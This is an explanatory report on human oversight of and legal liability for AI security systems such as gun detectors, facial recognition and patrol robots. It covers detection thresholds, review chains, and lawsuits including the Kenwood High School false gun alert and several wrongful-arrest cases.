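# Human oversight of autonomous surveillance and security systems, and liability for their errors

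## What these systems do, and what oversight and liability mean

An autonomous security system is a camera network, scanner, robot or drone that uses software to detect, identify or patrol, and raises alerts without a person watching each input. Police forces, schools, hospitals, stadiums and shops use these systems largely because software, unlike a guard, can monitor every camera in a building at once. The software makes mistakes, which can lead officers to search, detain or arrest an innocent person. Human oversight is people's work to catch these mistakes and limit the damage. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm the mistakes still cause.

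Four parties recur in this report. The maker develops and sells the system. The operator, such as a police force or a school district, runs it. A reviewer checks an alert before a responder, usually an officer or a guard, acts on it.

### From sensor to consequence

The path from a sensor to a search or an arrest has five steps. Software detects something in the video or signal and issues an alert. A reviewer confirms or rejects the alert. Someone then dispatches a responder, who acts. Few systems follow this sequence exactly, and the differences affect how useful the human check is.

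Gun detection on ordinary security cameras comes closest to the full chain. ZeroEyes, a US company, sells software that analyses live video from cameras the customer already owns. According to the company's *Visual Firearm Detection*, an analyst in its operations centre, employed by ZeroEyes rather than the school, reviews every detection before an alert goes out. ZeroEyes says local staff and police can then receive the alert in as little as three to five seconds, while one ZeroEyes employee phones people at the site and another calls the 911 centre.

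Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police want to find. At least 13 British forces have used it, with cameras on police vans or lampposts, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The software converts each face into a mathematical template and scores its similarity to the templates on the list. It produces an alert when a score exceeds a set threshold, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales. An operator compares the two images, and an officer on the street makes the final decision on whether to approach the person.

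Walk-through scanners shorten the chain from alert to action. Evolv Express, which visitors walk through at the entrance to a school or stadium, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, according to a statement by Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Evolv's web page *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* reports that more than four million people are screened a day. After an alert, a display shows staff whom to search and where. The same guard may read the alert and open the bag, in which case the search is the only check on the machine.

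Patrol robots do much of their work before any person is involved. Knightscope's K5 moves around car parks and campuses at walking pace, carrying cameras, thermal imaging and a licence plate reader. The company's brochure page, *The Autonomous Security Force*, sets out seven levels of escalation. In the lowest three, which need no human, sensors detect events, software sorts them, and machines reposition themselves or play voice warnings. The upper four involve a remote analyst, a supervisor, a guard and finally the police. Knightscope advertises that its software resolves the 90% of events that do not matter. If the software wrongly puts a real threat in that 90%, no reviewer will see it. Who watches the feeds depends on the customer. Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot* reports that police dispatchers or assigned officers can view them when a police agency hires the robot, while Knightscope's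 own analysts cover sites such as apartment complexes.

Police drones usually join the chain late, because it starts with a phone call rather than a sensor. In *Drone Debrief*, an article from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a retired officer from Campbell, California, describes a rooftop box that opens so that the drone can fly a pre-programmed route to the call and then send live video to officers. WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026) describes a case in Fairfax County, Virginia, in which a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow near a shopping mall. The drone arrived in 57 seconds, and its video showed a man in a mental health crisis holding a stick. This corrected the caller's error in time for officers to downgrade their response.

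### Where a person can stand

People who write about automation distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each action, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. The metaphor is vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing. An alert that needs the person's approval doesn't go out, while a process that the person can only halt continues. Someone who reads the logs a week later can change only what the system does next.

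A ZeroEyes analyst decides whether an alert goes out, a client can stop a Knightscope robot by ordering it to park, and a police employee who counts last month's false alerts checks the system's errors afterward. One system can have all three kinds of oversight.

Each form of oversight has a different weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every action as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Supervision becomes less reliable as the supervisor's attention fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume but finds individual harm late. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

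On Baum and Laux's definitions, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is still a gate, because nothing goes out without the reviewer's click. But the law demands more than this position in the process. The reviewer must also have the information, authority and readiness to intervene effectively. Baum and Laux distinguish live correction from later review by whether the intervention can come before the output takes effect, however many minutes that leaves. A security system's output takes effect in the street, so cancelling an alert on a screen corrects nothing until the cancellation reaches the officers already driving to the scene.

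### What "continuous" means

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its processes, outputs or context create risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In security work, these correspond roughly to overseeing a single alert, the system's operation, and the institution that runs it.

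For a single alert, continuous oversight means that a competent reviewer is on duty whenever the system is live and can reach the responders. A camera that runs all night is not under continuous oversight if its reviewer goes home at six.

Overseeing how the system runs takes longer than reviewing individual alerts. Somebody has to collect errors over days or weeks, look for patterns, and change the settings, retrain the software or move the camera. A reviewer may correctly reject forty false alerts in a week, but if nobody counts them, the system will probably produce about as many the next week. Continuity at this level means measuring errors without interruption, especially after a software update.

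An institution needs an outside body to check it. A regulator, auditor or court can ask whether a police force's watchlist is lawful, whether a school has trained its staff, and whether the operator should be using the system at all. The duty to keep records must be continuous, and so must the outside body's power to demand them and order changes, but nobody expects an inspector in the control room every day. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the ability to do it. A reviewer whose employer ignores every complaint about the software is in that position.

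### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A false alert is an alert for something that is not there: an umbrella that the software labels a rifle, or a match to the wrong person. A missed detection is a real weapon or wanted person that the system fails to flag. Two different fractions describe false alerts, and people often confuse them:

- False alert rate = false alerts ÷ everything scanned
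- False share of alerts = false alerts ÷ all alerts

Suppose a system scans 1,000 people and raises ten alerts, eight of them false. Its false alert rate is only 0.8%, but its false share of alerts is 80%. A responder needs the second figure because it is the probability that the person they are facing is the wrong one. The gap between the two figures is widest when the system is looking for something rare.

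Missed detections are harder to count because they leave no entry in the log. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) accepts only one way to measure how often facial recognition finds the people it should, which is to put known people, such as police staff, on a test watchlist and send them past the camera. An operator that never runs such a test can know how many false alerts its system produces without knowing how many people it misses.

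Detection software typically gives each input a score, and the operator or the maker sets the threshold score that triggers an alert. Some real targets score low because of poor light or a turned head, and some innocent lookalikes score high. Lowering the threshold therefore means fewer missed targets but more false alarms.

The British National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software against a watchlist of about 180,000 images, using video of 401 volunteers who had walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022.

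| Threshold | Correctly recognised | Missed | False alert rate | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.20% | 48 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 roughly halved the misses and multiplied the false alerts by 24. The watchlist was far larger than those police had used on the street, and the laboratory expects a list one tenth the size to produce about one tenth of the false alerts. The College of Policing advises a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most deployments. At a threshold of 45, the rate was 5.02% for Black women and zero for white women.

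Better software or better images can reduce both misses and false alarms, but adjusting a system's sensitivity trades one for the other, and operators face pressure in both directions. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the match threshold for searches of stored custody photographs after a review found bias against women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. According to an FTC complaint, officials at a school raised the sensitivity of their Evolv scanner after it missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

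### Who can be sued, and who pays

A person harmed by a false alert may be able to sue the responder who made the stop, the operator, the maker, and the reviewer's employer, if that is a separate firm. What the claimant must prove depends on the kind of liability.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant might argue that a guard ignored an image that plainly showed no gun, or that a school never trained its staff. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Product liability covers harm from defective products and falls mainly on their makers. It is often strict, so the claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness.

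Defects in this kind of software are hard to identify. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, give the example of a self-driving car whose software does not account for an unusually slippery stretch of road. Conventional product liability would not treat the failure to foresee every such circumstance as a design flaw. The same difficulty arises when a weapon detector scans an unfamiliar object in bad light. As machines gain autonomy, accidents become harder to attribute to any particular party, a problem that legal scholars call the "responsibility gap".

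Aviation offers a precedent that favours manufacturers. Guerra and colleagues found that US airlines, not manufacturers, have generally borne the liability for accidents involving autopilots. They give two reasons for the pattern today. Regulators examine aircraft so closely that an approved autopilot is unlikely to carry a reasonably foreseeable risk, and pilots have a duty to monitor the autopilot and override it when it becomes unsafe. The first reason applies poorly to gun detectors, because US federal law requires no comparable approval before a school buys one. A manufacturer can easily adapt the second by arguing that a human reviewer stood between its software and the arrest, so a reviewer meant to catch errors may also shift the blame for them to the operator. That defence looks much weaker where the manufacturer employs the reviewer.

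Immunity, indemnity and insurance also separate the party at fault from the party that pays. Immunity blocks a claim even if the defendant did wrong. In the United States, qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and few rights are clearly established for this technology because courts have barely considered it. Indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. A city may indemnify its officers, and a sales contract may require the customer to indemnify the maker. Insurance passes the loss to an insurer for a premium, and the insurer can charge careless operators more or refuse to cover them.

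The public bears the risk of errors in two ways. People often have no practical way to refuse being filmed or scanned, and responders stop some of them by mistake. They also fund the settlements through their taxes. In *Police Indemnification*, a study of 44 of the largest US law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones, the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police. New York City paid more than $117 million in 2025 to resolve lawsuits alleging police misconduct, according to the Legal Aid Society's *City Data* (2026). That total covers misconduct claims in general, not only those that began with an automated alert.

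Schwartz (2016), in *How Governments Pay*, then examined which public budgets the money comes from, which can affect whether paying changes anyone's behaviour. A police department that pays from its own budget has a reason to fix a bad threshold or replace a careless reviewer. If the city pays from general funds, the department may barely notice the cost.

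## A false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed four teenagers outside Kenwood High School because gun-detection software had misidentified something in one boy's hand as a firearm. The boys had been eating Doritos. Three school and police officials had looked at the image, seen no gun and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but the armed response still went ahead.

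### How the system works

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes the software and sells it as Gun Detect. Like ZeroEyes, it analyses video from cameras the customer already owns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software looks for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. It sends detections above a set threshold to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who forward the credible ones to the school's security team with video, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon and the alert's current status. The software does not try to recognise faces.

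The school district began using Omnilert in 2023 and had equipped all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, reports more than 7,000 cameras. A later state investigation counted 9,500, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The contract is worth $2.66 million and runs to May 2027, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). Matthews puts the cost of the monitoring service at $560,000 a year, or $5.09 per student. That is about $3,400 per school, far less than one guard's salary.

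The district adds a second human check. Safety staff in its central office either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but the district says this is only "for awareness purposes". Under this procedure, principals do not help decide whether to notify the police.

### The evening of 20 October

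Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three teammates for a ride home from football practice. At 7:04 p.m. the district received an alert from Omnilert. The company's spokesperson told The Banner that its monitoring team had reviewed the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds.

Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a police department employee who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it. According to the students' complaint, the system then sent a second text message announcing the cancellation.

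At 7:17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The students allege she sent him a screenshot from the original footage. Because school hours were over, he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to what the district's timeline calls a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes what happened next according to the complaint. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed all four, and searched them and their backpacks, but found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running, because "that would have been a real problem".

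The district and the students disagree on several points, or at least stress different facts. In its statement, the district describes alerts as going straight to its own safety staff and doesn't mention Omnilert's reviewers. The students allege that those reviewers saw the image first and missed the error. Omnilert also says its reviewers saw the image first.

The district also changed its account of the principal's conduct. Its spokesperson first said Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but within days said administrators should work directly with central office security. The students allege that Smith never acknowledged the cancellation and later texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips" with laughing emojis. State investigators recorded a more sympathetic version, in which she watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only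 after the police told her the grounds were clear.

Omnilert's spokesperson said the object in the image still looks like a gun to most people, and blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

### Why a 90% score is not a 90% chance

The students allege that the software flagged the object with 90% confidence. A detection score measures how strongly an image resembles the guns the software learned from. Reading this score as a 90% chance that Allen was holding a gun requires first checking that about 90% of images with that score contain guns. Even if the score passes this check in testing, it can overstate the chance of a gun in a school, where guns are much rarer than in the test images.

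Suppose a maker tests its software on a set of images, half of which show guns, and nine out of ten images that the software scores at 90% do show a gun. The score is accurate in this test, and an image with a gun is nine times as likely to receive it as an image without one. Now suppose that only one in 10,000 images from a school shows a gun. The odds that an image shows a gun are 1 to 9,999 before the software scores it. A score of 90% multiplies those odds by nine, which gives a chance of about 0.09%.

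These numbers are invented, but the district's record supports the same conclusion. Matthews reports that state investigators found Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district, and fewer than four required a call.

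The complaint describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, which is a stronger claim than the investigators made. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the false share may be lower. Either way, an Omnilert alert gives a principal reason to look at the picture but very rarely reason to call the police.

### Where the chain broke

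The software made the first error and Omnilert's reviewer made the second. The reviewer's error is easier to defend than it looks, because a remote reviewer who is unsure about a blurry image has good reason to send it to people who know the school. The low share of alerts that needed police suggests that Omnilert's staff routinely forwarded doubtful images. But the people who received these images could easily mistake them for confirmed gun sightings. Omnilert's spokesperson said that his colleagues had "verified" the image, and a principal told that a gun detection company has verified an image may reasonably think the company has found a gun.

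The district's reviewers quickly and correctly canceled the alert, but that changed only its status in Omnilert's system. It did not withdraw the first text message, disable the link to the video or stop anyone from passing the image on. According to The Banner, fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Any of them could prompt an armed response without going through the reviewers.

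Smith contacted the resource officer, who called the precinct. If either had asked the central office, the matter would have ended there. The police department had less excuse for not knowing the alert had been canceled, because one of its own employees had helped cancel it. Seventeen minutes after the cancellation, its officers were at the school with guns drawn.

The alert also lost information each time someone passed it on. Omnilert's alert was an image with a status attached. According to the district's timeline, the precinct's officers responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness saw. The alert concerned an object in one boy's hand, but the officers handcuffed four boys. The police department has said its officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be true, and if so,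 more of the blame falls on the people who provided the information.

### The Inspector General's report

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained that the system was ineffective and violated students' civil rights. Its November 2025 report confirmed the district's basic account but found faults in the design of the alerts and the training of the people who received them.

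Because of a design fault, a person who opened an alert on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could miss the text that cancelled the alert. Smith had done roughly this when she followed the link, paused the video and enlarged the image. The district told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance logs. Investigators also warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

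The Inspector General's office made three recommendations:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app rather than text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- School executives and police should train twice a year on the alert procedures.

The district accepted them. It said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025 and that police had reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

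Charles County, also in Maryland, provides some support for the first recommendation. It uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Banner that principals are not security experts and that his district has had no false positives. The claim about false positives probably depends on how he counts, since he also described asking principals to identify students who turned out to have toy weapons. But principals in his district learn of an alert from someone who has already assessed it, which prevents the mistake Smith made.

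All four teenagers are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected that this had affected the outcome. In its report, the Inspector General's office found no evidence of bias. It reasoned that the software analyzes only objects, not race or gender, and that the position and angle of Allen's hand, rather than the bag alone, had triggered the alert. Davis still disagrees. He told WMAR he thinks the system would not flag a white woman walking her dog, and asked whether the principal would have called the police on white students.

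The office's reasoning does not settle either of Davis's doubts. Software can make more errors on one group without receiving race as an input, as the face recognition software that the National Physical Laboratory tested did at a low threshold. Ruling out a similar pattern in gun detection would require comparing false alert rates across groups in similar light and with similar objects. A finding about software also cannot show how the principal would have judged the same picture of different boys.

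### Getting the cancellation to the officers

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, has proposed safeguards that go well beyond retraining. *Omnilert*, its web page about the case, recommends that police dispatch systems log every cancellation automatically. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell responding officers when a call began with an AI alert. Anyone who wanted to override a cancellation would first need the agreement of designated reviewers.

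These measures address the Kenwood failure more directly than the state's recommendations do. Training and a better app make a principal more likely to notice a cancellation, but a check at dispatch would work even if she missed it. However, the resource officer telephoned a precinct, and a dispatcher can look up an alert only if the caller mentions it. Dispatchers would therefore need to ask, for every report of a gun at a school with such a system, whether a person saw the weapon or software flagged it.

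The group also wants officers to form their own reasonable suspicion of each person they stop. Neither an AI alert alone nor standing near someone in the picture would justify a stop or search. This rule would matter even for an alert that nobody had cancelled, since three of the boys at Kenwood were only near the object in the image. But officers who believe a student has a gun will want to control everyone within reach, and slowing them down could be dangerous in the rare case when the alert is right. Telling them that the report came from software, and that fewer than one such alert in a hundred has needed police, would help them weigh that danger.

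### Allen v. Omnilert

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. No court has yet tested their allegations. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists claims under the US Constitution, Maryland's Declaration of Rights and the state's common law, including negligence and gross negligence.

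The students allege that Omnilert was negligent in providing its service. Its software misread the image and its reviewers failed to notice, although the company had advertised "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and software that could tell guns from common objects. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, presents the case as a test for the whole industry. Omnilert apologised to the students and their families for the fright and said it was studying the complaint. It had earlier maintained that the process worked as intended.

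Omnilert cannot easily avoid liability by pointing to human review, because the first reviewers were its own. Its better argument is that it did not legally cause the harm, since the district caught the mistake within two minutes and the police came only because school staff departed from the district's procedure. The students can answer that Omnilert designed the messages, and that a cancellation users can hide by zooming in is a foreseeable cause of this kind of accident.

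The students' claim against Baltimore County is that police officers stopped and searched them unlawfully. They are suing under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. A county is not liable under that statute merely because it employs the officer. The students must show that the county's own policy, practice or failure to train caused the violation, so the lack of safeguards between the alert system and the precinct has some bearing on the claim. A county spokesperson declined to comment on pending litigation.

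The students argue that the school board owed them adequate procedures to keep a false alert from leading to an armed response. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that officials introduced the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The allegation is overstated, since the district had a protocol and its reviewers followed it. A stronger criticism is that the protocol relied on fifteen people to notice a text message. The board did not immediately respond to the Guardian, but TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported that the district has continued to stand by the system.

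The principal allegedly forwarded an old image without checking whether the alert was still active. She did not immediately comment. The officers' liability depends on how far they could rely on what they heard. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that police may stop someone based on another department's bulletin if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. If they did not, the stop is unlawful, though the officers who made it may have a good-faith defence against a damages claim. At Kenwood, the officials responsible for assessing the alert had concluded that there was no gun. The stop may therefore have been unlawful even if each officer acted reasonably, and qualified immunity might still protect the officers from paying damages.

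The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want an order barring the county and the school board from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until they adopt adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Such an order would change how the system operates, which damages alone might not do. According to the complaint, the software is still running at Kenwood.

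Maryland's Local Government Tort Claims Act caps a county's liability under state law at $400,000 per person and $800,000 per incident, with a separate limit of $890,000 per incident for constitutional violations by police. If four students won under the police limit, they would receive about $222,500 each. Another state statute lets a school board claim immunity for sums above its insurance cover, or above $400,000 if it insures itself. These limits do not apply to the federal claims or protect Omnilert. The students can seek punitive damages only from the company and the individuals, because neither state nor federal law allows them against a county.

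### The gun the system missed in Nashville

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same product had failed to detect a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded other students before he killed himself. The school had Omnilert under a 2023 district contract that NDTV values at $1 million, but the system raised no alert before the shooting.

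The school district and Omnilert agree that the system missed the gun, but they explain the failure differently. The district said that the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it was pointing at a different part of the room. The company believes that the gunman kept his weapon hidden until he began shooting. It also said that the cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns, and the company took this as proof that the software worked.

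If Omnilert is right that the gun never appeared in the video, a more sensitive threshold would not have helped. A better reviewer would not have helped either, because reviewers see only what the software flags. Someone could have exposed this weakness before the emergency by carrying a replica gun through the cafeteria while the school was empty and recording where the system failed to react. Even that test would not help with a weapon under a coat, which cameras of this kind cannot see.

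Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5, he is suing Omnilert for product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law, and the installer for negligence in setting up, testing and maintaining the system. He seeks compensatory damages and triple damages under the consumer law. Omnilert denies that its product malfunctioned, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

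In both cases Omnilert maintains that its product worked as designed and that the customer's decisions determined the result. Henin also alleges a failure to warn, and that claim could succeed even if Omnilert is right. *Legal Brief* (2026), a column by the lawyer Timothy Pastore in Security Business, calls it perhaps the most consequential part of the suit. Omnilert could be liable for not telling schools clearly enough that detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible. A district that knew this might still have chosen to cover a quarter of its cameras, but it would have known what it was leaving out.

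Henin's lawyers rely heavily on Omnilert's advertising, which promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired". They allege that after the shooting the company removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. They may not be able to use those changes to prove fault. Pastore points out that courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements for that purpose, so that defendants aren't discouraged from making them.

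## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches in the United States

A false facial recognition match takes longer to expose than the false alert at Kenwood High School, which a search of the boys disproved, because the person police arrest looks like the suspect and may have to prove they were somewhere else. According to *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, a statement from the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida, 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. Some of them spent months in jail.

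### How a search finds a convincing stranger

Most of these cases begin with a still image, often from a bank's or shop's camera, rather than a live scan of people in the street. The software compares the face in the image with every photo in a database of driving licence photos, police mugshots or pictures from the web. It scores each photo for similarity and lists the closest ones in order. Many police systems return a set number of candidates however low the scores are, so they always produce a top result, even when the culprit is not in the database.

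The problem gets worse as the database grows, because a larger database includes more lookalikes, although it is also more likely to include the culprit. Suppose that photos of two different people have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above a high similarity threshold. A search of 20 million photos will then return about 20 people who are not the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. If the culprit is in the database and also scores above the threshold, each of the 21 candidates has roughly a 5% chance of being the right one before anyone looks at other evidence.

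Facial recognition software gave Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Like Omnilert's 90%, the score measured resemblance, not the chance of guilt. Police accused Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Dillon's behalf, alleges that the software returned a list of possible matches and that an officer treated the result as nearly certain.

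An officer who compares the two pictures will usually see a likeness, because the software picked the candidate out of millions for that likeness. The same problem affects photo line-ups, in which police typically show a witness the suspect's picture among several others that fit the witness's description. A suspect found through a face search will probably resemble the culprit more than the others do, even if innocent. If the witness picks that suspect, the identification adds little to the software's match, although it looks like independent evidence.

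Detroit police have wrongfully arrested at least two people after facial recognition matches. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. His old licence photo had ranked ninth in the search results, and the security contractor who picked him from a line-up had seen the thief only on video. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had chosen her picture from a line-up that police assembled after a face match.

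### Osorio v. Kilmer and the detective's liability

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, had identified him through facial recognition. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone and failed to verify his identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

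The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning that the facts must give a reasonable officer good grounds to believe that this person committed a crime. This is much less than the proof needed to convict at trial, and the Supreme Court has declined to define it as a numerical probability. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

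A warrant normally gives an officer some protection, because a judge has agreed that there was probable cause. But the judge relies on what the officer writes in the application. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a warrant is invalid if the officer knowingly or recklessly included a false statement and the application would not show probable cause without it. Lower courts treat omissions in much the same way, adding the missing facts to the application and asking whether it would still justify a warrant. Meredith found "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

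Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith refused Kilmer immunity at this stage. The rules against arresting people without probable cause and against misleading the judge who issues a warrant predate facial recognition.

The ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Kilmer can claim immunity again after both sides have gathered evidence. He can also appeal the denial of immunity immediately, but that would carry some risk for other officers. A trial judge's decision binds no other court, but if the federal appeals court agreed with Meredith in a published opinion, police in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee would find it much harder to argue that the law was unclear.

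### Angela Lipps and a match from another police force

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank thefts, but she alleges that she had never been to the state.

ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) takes its account from Lipps's complaint. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had searched for the face on a fake identity card that a woman had used at several banks. The software returned Lipps's social media photo as a potential lead. Such a search can at best identify the person pictured on the card, not the person who used it, and a fraudster has good reason to use someone else's picture.

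Lipps alleges that the woman in the banks' surveillance video differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos. She accuses Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective who requested the warrant, of failing to investigate thoroughly first. She and her lawyer later produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors then dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. She says that by then she had lost her home, car and other belongings, and that her jailers had denied her medication and dentures.

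Lipps sued Heck and the city of Fargo for $10 million in September 2026, alleging false arrest, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution. She also alleges that the police department failed to train and supervise officers who used facial recognition. The suit is still at an early stage.

Fargo will probably dispute how much of Lipps's detention the match caused. Authorities in Carter County, Tennessee, held her for several months while they resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences, so Fargo can argue that she would have spent some of that time in jail anyway. Lipps can reply that the authorities might not have pursued those violations that summer without Fargo's warrant. After her transfer to North Dakota, she stayed in jail because she could not pay a $100,000 bond, and Fargo will find it harder to blame Tennessee for that time.

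Heck can also point out that he did not run the search, and Lipps does not claim that he did. This defence is weak if the match was his main evidence. As in *Hensley*, a case on police bulletins, an officer who relies on another force's information has weaker grounds if that force's knowledge has gaps. West Fargo had a potential lead, and sharing it with police in another city did not make it probable cause.

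### The Reno casino match and the city's liability

In September 2023, security guards stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino used facial recognition software to compare visitors with a list of banned people. The software had matched Killinger, reportedly with "100 percent certainty", to a man banned for falling asleep on the property.

Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a Nevada driving licence with his photo. Richard Jager, the police officer who answered the casino's call, phoned his sergeant about the conflict. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that police could confirm his identity from fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager came to suspect that Killinger had help from someone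 at the state's motor vehicle department. This is an extreme case of automation bias, because Jager trusted the match over a licence that should have made him doubt it.

Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs and says he needed treatment for his shoulder. He sued, and the Peppermill settled before trial. In January 2026, Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened and that a match of this kind needed corroboration, which he did not have. Two months later, Judge Miranda Du let Killinger add the city of Reno as a defendant.

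Reno, like Baltimore County in the Kenwood case, can be held liable under Section 1983 only for its own policy, practice or failure to train. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), reasoning that the statute applies only to those who cause a violation.

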